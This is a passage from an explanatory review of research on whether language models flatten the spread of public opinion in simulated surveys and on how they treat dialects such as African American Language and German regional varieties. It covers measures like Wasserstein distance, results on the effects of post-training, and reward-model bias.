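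Wasserstein distance is the least movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one set of answers into the other. To turn Model A's answers into the town's, we move 30 per cent of them one step from 2 to 1, 10 per cent one step from 3 to 4, and 10 per cent two steps from 3 to 5. That makes 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. If F(k) is the share of answers at k or lower on a scale with K points, the general formula is

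W = |F_model(1) − F_people(1)| + … + |F_model(K−1) − F_people(K−1)|

This measure counts a near miss as a smaller error than an answer at the opposite end of the scale, whereas total variation distance counts both equally.

Survey comparisons need to measure both the average opinion and the spread of opinion. Models A and B both match the town's average exactly, but none of Model A's answers support flooding the meadows. Model C matches the town's spread but reverses its opinion.

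### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and newer models

Two studies from 2023 established the method. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls, and used it to compare nine models with 60 groups of Americans. On most topics, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability of more than 99 per cent, often the option most common among liberals and moderates. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, and used it to test one Anthropic model. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the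 United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, although 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it. Asking in Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians. Naming Russia in the prompt did, but it could also exaggerate Russian views. With Russia named, the model gave a probability of 74 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of Russians chose.

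Newer models still answer too uniformly. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured a dispersion retention of 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4, 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.69 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.87, but it was among the least accurate models, and about a sixth of its answers were unreadable.

### Ziaei's comparison of training stages

Ziaei used 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey. The respondents came from 12 countries, and the six questions concerned family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality and wife-beating. For each pair, the model read a roughly 60-word description of the respondent, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values, and then predicted that person's answer as a single number. Ziaei always took the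 model's most likely answer, so the spread comes entirely from the model answering differently for different respondents.

Eleven of the models had no special training on surveys. Four of them are successive stages of one model, from the base model Llama 3.1 70B through the three versions of Tulu 3 built from it. Ziaei further trained the preference-tuned version on survey answers. The psychology abbreviation WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and here covers Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

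| Stage | Exact answers correct | Dispersion retention | In the 5 WEIRD countries | In the 7 others | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
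| Preference-tuned version, trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Instruction tuning removed half the spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also created a gap between Western and non-Western countries that the base model did not have. The other non-Qwen models showed similar gaps of at least 0.20, but the gap in the Qwen models was at most 0.08, so post-training does not always put non-Western countries at a disadvantage.

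Some of the spread in the base model's answers was probably noise, since they were off by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 after instruction tuning. Even so, the overall distribution of its answers was closer to people's than any other model's in the study.

The version trained on survey answers was the most accurate, but it kept only 11 per cent of the spread of opinion for Nigeria and 16 per cent for Ethiopia, compared with 87 per cent for Britain. Its accuracy was higher for Nigeria (60.9 per cent) than for Britain (53.5 per cent), so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that it represented Nigerians better. Always giving each country's most common answer to each question would be 63.2 per cent accurate but would show no spread.

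Any method that predicts one answer from a short description loses some spread, because people who fit the same description disagree. The variance of their answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between descriptions + average variance within each description

A model that gives one answer per description can reproduce only the differences between descriptions, not the differences among people who share one. Ziaei calculated that always giving the average answer for each description would keep about 0.31 of the spread. The survey-trained model's spread was below the corresponding figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, which suggests that it failed to reproduce some differences that could be predicted from the descriptions.

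The comparison is rough because the model gave the most likely answer rather than the average. If the most common answer is the same for every description of a respondent, even a perfect model would give it every time and show no spread. The question of whether a man can be justified in beating his wife is close to this case. The survey-trained model answered 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. The most common human answer was also 1, but the average in Kenya was 3.44 out of 10.

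*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that prediction itself narrows answers. The researchers gave three language models Taiwanese voters' answers to 28 questions and asked them to predict each voter's answers to 14 others. The models' predictions kept between 0.67 and 0.85 of the spread in the voters' actual answers. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, kept 0.72 when trained on the same survey. The language models had some help because their prompts included the share of the whole population that gave each answer.

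### Attempts to restore the spread

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most likely answer. At 0 it never does, and at 1 it picks answers according to the probabilities it has learned. If the survey-trained model had learned that 40 per cent of people like a given respondent answer differently, it would also answer differently about 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Ziaei found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers and increased dispersion retention from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model had come to assign almost all the probability to its most likely answer.

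Temperatures above 1, which Ziaei did not test, may help with multiple-choice questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) used a small model and OpinionQA, and found that a single well-chosen temperature reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question, capped at 10, reduced it to 0.11, but choosing those temperatures requires already knowing how people answered. No temperature can correct a model that ranks the options in the wrong order.

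Ziaei also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. One version received a reward for each answer in proportion to how many people in that country gave it. Dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21 because this reward, though based on the human distribution, is highest when the model always gives the majority's answer. If 60 per cent of people answer 1 and 40 per cent answer 2, always answering 1 gives an average reward of 0.6, while matching the population gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

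Ziaei got better results by mixing two models, taking a random 5 per cent of answers from the original Qwen 3.5 9B and the rest from the survey-trained model. On data not used to choose the mixture, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Retention for Nigeria rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

Ziaei calls the added model "unaligned", but it is instruction-tuned and lacks only the survey training. It answered only 39 per cent of the questions correctly. A few stray answers can raise the standard deviation a lot. If 95 per cent of answers on a ten-point scale are 1 and the rest are 5, the standard deviation is 0.87. The small improvement in Wasserstein distance suggests that some of the recovered spread was real, but much of it could be error.

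Training on survey data can widen the spread of a model's answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the human answers had an average variance of 0.10. The original model's variance was 0.06, and training on earlier survey data raised it to 0.09. Although this was close to the human variance, a statistical test still distinguished the distribution of the model's answers from that of people's on almost all of the 22 questions.

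Jo also reduced the distance to 0.13 on new questions by training the model on the share of people who chose each answer. Ziaei's main method instead taught the model to prefer one respondent's answer over another's. This difference may explain why Jo's training brought answers closer to the human shares while Ziaei's reduced the spread of answers.

### Why the loss came before preference tuning

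The formula for preference tuning predicts that it exaggerates majority opinions. This can be true even though, in the Tulu series, the spread of answers had already halved before preference tuning, which then raised it slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64.

Ziaei measured spread using only the model's most likely answer for each respondent, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose a model assigns "agree" a probability of 60 per cent for a Kenyan respondent before preference tuning and 98 per cent after it. The most likely answer is "agree" both times, so the measured spread does not change, even though the probability of any other answer has fallen from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. The temperature test could detect such a change, but Ziaei ran it only on the survey-trained models. Santurkar and colleagues did use the probabilities, and the model they found to be extremely certain, text-davinci-003,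 had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The topics covered by the preference data also matter, because the formula changes a model's odds only where raters lean one way. A dataset about programming and letter-writing may therefore have little effect on answers about religion.

The narrowing can also begin with instruction data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of training stages on different data. At each stage they generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

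| Version | Main source of instruction answers | Lost at instruction tuning | Lost at preference tuning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Two reasoning models | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Instruct | Several models and sources | 38% | 23% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's diversity. Preference tuning removed little diversity from the Think version, perhaps because little remained. The comparison isn't clean, because the Instruct version started from the instruction-tuned Think model and regained some diversity from its broader data. It still shows that changing the data can change the stage at which diversity disappears. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) also finds very similar outputs after instruction tuning, before any preference tuning.

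The language models that write answers for instruction tuning have usually been preference-tuned already. A new model trained on their answers may therefore inherit the effects of that preference tuning during its instruction stage. None of these studies tests this explanation.

Diversity of meaning differs from diversity of opinion. On prompts about contested values, the Think version's diversity fell by 78 per cent, but its answers still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected several viewpoints or only inconsistency.

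The prompt may also explain part of Ziaei's largest drop. The base model received plain text to complete, while the tuned versions received a chat instruction to simulate a respondent. A better test would ask every version of the model each question many times for the same respondent, at a temperature of 1, and check how the preference data divide on the same topics. Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by training one copy of the base model on instruction answers by many people and another on answers by one model, then using the same preference data for both.

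### Answering as people do, and stating how people answer

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studies of simulated opinion disagree partly because they test two different abilities. In emulation, a model answers as one person, and researchers add up many such answers. In estimation, the model directly predicts the percentage of people who would choose each option.

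The study compared three base models with their post-trained counterparts on 59 Pew questions about economics, for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model matched each answer to one of the four options. The results are average Wasserstein distances, so lower values mean a closer match to human opinion.

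| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Dividing the answers equally among the four options would give a distance of 0.582. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than that when they answered as people, even at a high temperature of 1.5. The base models were better at emulation than their post-trained versions in every comparison. Post-training improved estimation for two pairs and made almost no difference for the 7B pair. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on estimation, had the lowest distance, 0.267.

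Post-training can therefore make a model's answers less varied without making it worse at estimating public opinion. An assistant that always recommends the flood wall might still correctly report that a tenth of the town would rather flood the meadows. But Pew has published these answers, which it collected in 2019, so the results may have been in the models' pretraining data. Nobody has published a poll of the farmer's town, so a model's estimate for it could be much worse.

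Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also found that asking for percentages helps. They measured the difference between models' and people's answers on a scale where 0 means identical. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the World Values Survey, the difference fell from 0.274 with single answers to 0.037 with percentages. But estimates can exaggerate disagreement. When Ziaei had GPT-4o state percentages and then drew answers from them, dispersion retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34. On the importance of family, on which nearly all people agree, the answers had twice the human spread.

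### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

A model can match a country's overall spread and still misrepresent the groups within it. Suppose half the town's residents are farmers and half are shopkeepers. The farmers average 2.7 on the question about the meadows and the shopkeepers 2.1, with plenty of disagreement in both groups. A model that answers 4 for every farmer and 2 for every shopkeeper would have a dispersion retention of 0.78, which seems reasonable. But it would show no disagreement within either group and a gap between them more than three times the real one.

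Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared free-text answers from 3,200 people in 16 demographic groups with those of four models from 2023. Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did for every group. On questions with five possible positions, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. When the models described life as a non-binary person, they often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while human participants also described using several sets of pronouns or doubting whether they "qualified". At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4's answers became incoherent but were still less varied than people's.

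Wang and colleagues also found that some answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than what its members wrote. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A likely reason is that web text rarely identifies its author, and phrases such as "blind person" often appear in writing by sighted people. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre in the prompt instead of "Black man" often produced answers closer to those of group members.

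Newer models still exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on American and international surveys. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the models' answers it explained up to about 67 per cent. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. None of the four predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of the usual answers from people with the same background. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size.

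When language models simulate survey respondents, their accuracy in comparing countries comes mostly from being given the country's name. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. When one model was given only a respondent's sex and age, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Adding further details about respondents, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it. Averaging neighbouring countries' real answers, without a language model, ranked countries about as well and estimated their average answers far more accurately.

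Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to individuals' real answers. The median correlation was at most 0.028, while an ordinary statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21. The simulated answers had about 0.6 of the spread of the human ones, but a repeated run showed that 95 per cent of the variation within countries was random, so most of that spread gave no information about who holds which opinion. These models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may use personal details better.

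### Wording, option order and scale labels

A common objection to this work is that a model's survey answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that the option letter a model gives the highest probability often doesn't match the answer it writes out in full.

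Correcting for the order of answer options can leave very little opinion to measure. If a model picks the first of two options 70 per cent of the time regardless of content, averaging over both orders gives a 50/50 split. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which such corrections moved models' answers towards an even split. Answers picked at random can also have a lot of spread, so high dispersion retention is good evidence of preserved viewpoints only if the answers also follow the differences between people.

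How a prompt labels the response scale can reverse a result. Chuyao Wang's models ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In ten of the 11, the numbers ran in the opposite direction to the question's wording, and the prompt gave only a range such as 1 to 5. Naming the two ends of the scale in words removed most of the reversals. The original answers apparently reflected some real differences between the countries, but with the wrong end of the scale taken to mean "agree". Ziaei's prompt template also gives only a numerical range, so similar errors could affect those results unless the question text named the ends.

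The objection applies most strongly to exact figures for one model and one prompt. The finding that post-training narrows answers is less vulnerable, because Grief-Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in free-text answers, where the model was given no options. However, they used different prompts for base and post-trained models, and the classifications made by the model that sorted the answers matched a human annotator's only 74 per cent of the time.

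### Whether an assistant should mirror a population

Another objection is that an assistant has no duty to answer as a population would. Few people would want a chatbot to defend wife-beating as often as survey respondents do. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that matched public opinion perfectly could reproduce people's prejudices, and they advise developers not to treat the measure as a target. Leaving out the few dissenters may also do little harm on a question where nearly everyone agrees.

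This objection is persuasive for an assistant's own advice, but not for every use. Companies and researchers already use models in place of survey respondents, and leaving out a minority's views there is an error. Chen and colleagues calculated that a team using the simulated answers to find the group most in favour of something would pick the wrong group at least half the time. A user who asks a model to speak as a Nigerian voter also wants something better than a single stereotype, which requires steerable pluralism.

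Survey scores are weak evidence of whether users who ask for ordinary advice will hear minority views, because a model can have distributional pluralism (its answers over many samples match a population's spread of opinion) without Overton pluralism (a single answer presents the range of reasonable views), or the reverse. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether the opinions models express in multiple-choice answers appear in conversation.

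## Dialect tests: the same message in different varieties of a language

Dialect tests keep the message the same and change the variety, so they can show how a model treats someone who expresses a common opinion in a less common variety. Survey questions can't show this because they use standard language and fixed answers. Dialect tests can reveal three failures, each with its own remedy: a model may misunderstand the variety, rate its speakers lower, or switch to the standard variety without being asked. For example, a model could perfectly understand a man in Mississippi who writes "The creek be rising before the gauge show it" and still rate him as uneducated.

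### The matched-guise design

Since at least 1960, linguists have played listeners recordings in two languages or dialects, often by the same speaker, and asked what the speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models. One of their pairs begins like this:

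- African American Language (AAL): "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"
- Mainstream American English: "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"

Both versions go on to give the same reason, that such dreams feel too real. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made each of a list of adjectives as the next word. An adjective's association with AAL is the average, over all pairs, of

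log [ P(adjective after the AAL text) / P(adjective after the mainstream text) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after the AAL text and 0.002 after the other text, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A score of zero means the variety makes no difference. Neither prompt mentions race, so any difference comes from the two texts.

The two texts must therefore match in everything except the variety, which is difficult. "The creek be rising" is closer in meaning to "the creek is usually rising" than to "the creek is rising". The texts can also differ in informality. The AAL version of the dream tweet has the spellings "cus" and "feelin", which casual writers of many varieties use, so a model might react to the spelling and not to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues checked for this by testing eight features of AAL separately, including "be" for habitual actions, and found that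 each one evoked the stereotypes. They also tested texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that a general reaction to errors or to dialect did not explain the results.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAL paired with translations into mainstream English, and 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. The unrelated tweets are more realistic, because people who speak differently often write about different things, but they reintroduce differences in subject that the matched pairs remove.

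### Misunderstanding a variety

A model that interprets both versions of a message correctly should give them the same label in a simple classification task. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models labelled 17,479 tweets in African American Language, and translations into mainstream English by Google's Gemini, as positive, negative or neutral. The share of pairs with different labels ranged from 15 per cent for Gemma 3 to 53 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

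Some of those differences have nothing to do with dialect. The researchers also had Gemini translate the mainstream versions back into AAL, producing a second AAL version of each tweet. Their published figures imply that Llama 3.1 70B gave the two AAL versions the same label only about 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 47 per cent for AAL and mainstream versions. Its labels, like those of a DeepSeek model, were unstable regardless of variety. The other four models changed their label for roughly 3 to 8 per cent of the AAL pairs, compared with 15 to 22 per cent when the variety changed. This is good evidence of a dialect effect, though a smaller one than the headline range suggests, and it does not show which of the two labels was wrong.

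Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAL text better than smaller models did, but associated its speakers with negative stereotypes more strongly. Adding more AAL to the training data might therefore fix models' poor understanding of it without reducing the stereotyping.

### Judging the speaker

Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that recorded Americans' stereotypes of ethnic groups. They tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. According to the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), GPT-4 linked AAL most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers instead asked it explicitly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and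 "brilliant". When the prompts named African Americans, the stereotypes were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, than in its predecessor GPT-3. The stereotypes that AAL evoked did not differ significantly between the two models.

The models also decided hypothetical criminal trials. When the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted AAL speakers 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of mainstream English 62.1 per cent. When sentencing defendants for first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of AAL speakers and 22.8 per cent of speakers of mainstream English. A court would not normally convict someone on the evidence of an unrelated tweet, so these figures are better evidence of an association in the models than of what would happen in a real trial.

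Newer models show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both mainstream English and AAL.

| Question about the text or its writer | Average change in "yes" answers when the text is in AAL | Models that changed in this direction |
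|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap, for professionalism, is the easiest to defend, since "professional" often means little more than "in the standard variety". The gaps for intelligence and prison are harder to defend. Llama 4 Maverick never answered that a writer of mainstream English was likely to have been in prison, but it did so for 22 per cent of the AAL versions. Törnberg produced the AAL texts by applying nine rules, one of which changes "-ing" to "-in'", and had no casual mainstream version for comparison, so part of every gap may be a reaction to informality.

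Törnberg may also have enlarged the gaps by putting ten texts, in a random mixture of the two varieties, in each prompt. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, took the pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used and had three models rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap by Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models saw one tweet at a time, *d* for how articulate the tweet seemed was between 0.59 and 0.69. When they saw both versions together, DeepSeek-V3's *d* values rose by an average of 52 per cent across the traits, and the other two models' gaps mostly grew as well. Further Llama models did not consistently show the increase. The effect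 matters for hiring because an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them side by side.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAL tweet the same scores it had given the mainstream version. With the tweets side by side, the training narrowed the gap for four traits and widened it for eight.

A study of German suggests the problem extends beyond race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Alemannic. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then presented ten models with two writers, one of the dialect version and one of the standard German version.

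In the association task, the model assigned each of ten adjectives to one writer or the other. Half the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as "uneducated", and half fitted its opposite. The score is

(share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean uneducated and four of the other writer's five mean educated, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a choice, such as which writer should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. A stereotypical choice scored +1 and the reverse scored −1.

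On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task. The decision score means it made the stereotypical choice about 19 times out of 20. Because the model had to choose one option, a slight but consistent preference could produce a score this high. Some inferences are also more unfair than others. Guessing that a dialect writer lives in the countryside is reasonable if dialects are more common there, but guessing that the writer is careless is not. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but nine of the 14 significant results for friendliness in the association task went in the opposite direction.

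Bui and colleagues also compared the dialect passages with standard German in which they had garbled about half the words. Except on friendliness, the models were more biased against the dialect than against the garbled text, so bad spelling alone does not explain the bias. Three of the seven varieties, Low German, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian, often count as separate languages, but the pattern was much the same for all seven.

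The studies' results appear to conflict on whether naming a group reduces or increases bias. Hofmann and colleagues got flattering answers when they named African Americans, and all 19 models in Törnberg's study rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically White ones. But for German, telling a model that someone "writes in Bavarian dialect" usually increased the bias more than showing it the dialect did, and Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps in two of their three models when they labelled the side-by-side tweets by dialect. This is probably because developers have trained models to be careful about race and people's names, which auditors often check, but not about the names of dialects.

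### From a reward model's score to a tuned model

Preference tuning could pass this kind of prejudice on to a model's own writing. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into AAL with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

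All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in AAL than in mainstream English. Average accuracy fell from about 78 to 74 per cent, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher in AAL. Mire and colleagues translated the answers as well as the prompts, so the test doesn't measure accuracy in the more common situation where a user writes in AAL and both candidate answers are in mainstream English.

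The reward models also gave the mainstream version of an answer a higher score than the AAL version, with *d* between 0.44 and 1.03. The variety of the prompt made little difference, as *d* averaged 0.62 for prompts in mainstream English and 0.57 for prompts in AAL. If the score differences follow a bell curve, 0.57 means that the mainstream answer to an AAL prompt scores higher in about seven pairs out of ten.

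The formula for preference tuning multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the penalty weight. Suppose a user writes in AAL and the reference model replies in mainstream English nine times out of ten. If the reward model scores the mainstream reply 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 66 to 1, and the share of AAL replies falls from 10 per cent to 1.5. Because only the difference in rewards matters, a reward model that gave every answer to an AAL speaker the same low score would not change how the model replies to that speaker.

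How often this happens depends on whether reward models give lower scores to real AAL or only to AAL generated by rules. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Nine reward models scored the AAL significantly higher, six scored the mainstream English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, a format that is rare in reward model training. The direction of translation may also matter. In the RewardBench pairs, the AAL version was the translation, and it scored lower. In the human-written pairs, the mainstream version was usually the translation, and it scored lower slightly more often than higher. A tendency to score original text above translated text would help explain both results, so the evidence that reward models penalise AAL itself is weaker than the first set of scores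 suggests.

### Drifting to the standard variety

A model can favour one variety of a language without prejudice against another, simply because that variety is more common in its data. British English is a good test of this because it has plenty of prestige. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of British and American forms and tracked them through the stages of model development.

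In six pretraining collections, American spellings made up between 73 and 87 per cent of the matched forms, and American vocabulary between 61 and 75 per cent. The American share was 76 per cent across 21 post-training datasets. Tokenisers split British vocabulary into 13 to 19 per cent more pieces than its American equivalents. A tokeniser can also carry this difference from one developer to another. For example, StableLM 2, from a British company, splits all the test words exactly as GPT-4 does. Five base models and their post-trained versions all predicted sentences with the British form less well than those with the American form, even when both sentences had the same number of pieces. The gap was larger after post-training in all five families.

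Nayeem and Rafiei then asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words and used a program to classify each answer as American or British English from its short word sequences.

| Model | Formal questions: share American by default | Formal: when asked for British English | Informal questions: share American by default | Informal: when asked for British English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (United States) | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
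| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 24B (France) | 74% | 48% | 72% | 39% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B (Britain) | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The program's errors explain only part of this. On news articles it mistook roughly 10 per cent of the British passages for American ones, far fewer than the 45 per cent for GPT-4o, although it may do worse on short answers to general questions. By default, the models' answers were American about as often as the pretraining text, 72 to 80 per cent of which the program classified as American. On this measure, at least, the models seem to reproduce the imbalance in their data more than exaggerate it. Simply asking for British English also changed the larger models' answers a good deal, which suggests that they can write it but don't do so unprompted.

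AAL speakers face a stronger version of this default. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six models the beginning of a tweet and asked them to choose between an AAL and a mainstream ending. On a test set of 2,000 pairs, the models chose the matching ending for 76 to 89 per cent of the mainstream beginnings but only 30 to 44 per cent of the AAL ones. Gemma 3 had been an exception in an earlier run on the full collection, where it matched AAL 63 per cent of the time, but it matched only 43 per cent on the test set, so results for single models are not very stable.

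Another reason for caution is that the AAL endings came from real tweets, with their slips and slang, while Gemini wrote the mainstream ones. Language models tend to predict machine-written text easily, so they could favor the mainstream endings regardless of dialect. Using Gemini's AAL translations as the competing endings would have removed this difference.

The models could evidently produce better AAL than they normally did, since the researchers changed the behaviour without further training. They averaged the difference between a model's internal state after AAL text and after the mainstream equivalent, and added that average at four layers while the model was running. This raised the share of matching AAL endings by 18 to 24 percentage points and barely affected the mainstream results. Three native speakers on the research team compared what the models wrote with and without the adjustment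 for 200 AAL beginnings, without knowing which was which. They judged the adjusted version the better dialect match in 73 per cent of cases and the original in about 10 per cent. They found the original exaggerated in 35 per cent of cases and the adjusted version in 5 per cent.

Despite the word "correct" in the title, choosing an ending differs from altering what somebody has already written. A direct test would give a model an AAL post, ask it to fix only the typing errors, and count how many grammatical features of AAL it removed.

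### Rule-made, translated and natural dialect

The studies obtain their dialect text in three ways, each with its own weakness. Rules give the researcher the most control, because the researcher knows exactly what has changed. But a program applies a rule wherever it can, while people use a feature only some of the time. AAL speakers rated text produced by the pronunciation rules in *Rejected Dialects* 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for sounding natural. A low score for such text may be a reaction to its oddness. Artificial text can also understate the effects of real AAL, as it did in two studies cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. A result that rests on rules alone, like Törnberg's, could therefore be too high or too low.

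Natural tweets avoid the oddness, but a person or a machine has to translate them, and the translation may also tidy them up. In the best-known collection, which supplies most of the tweets in these studies, the writers' varieties were inferred from the tweets' locations and the words people used, without asking the writers. Tweets are also a poor guide to speech, or to how the same people write to a doctor or an employer. German dialects are mainly spoken too, and the people who write encyclopedia articles in them are an unusual group.

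Matched texts of any kind can show that a model reacts to linguistic form, but not how often this harms real speakers, because many people switch to the standard variety when they expect to be judged. A better test would have people who speak both varieties write each message three times, in their dialect, in casual mainstream English and in formal mainstream English. The gap between the two mainstream versions would measure the penalty for informality, and the gap between the dialect and casual mainstream versions would measure the remaining penalty for the dialect itself.

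## Studies of output and writing: do models make texts more alike?

When a model shifts towards standard English for one user, it probably does the same for many others, so a loss that hardly matters in one answer could make a large body of writing less varied. Researchers have looked for this effect in models' own answers, in texts that people write with a model's help, and in models trained on the output of earlier models.

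### The same question asked 50 times

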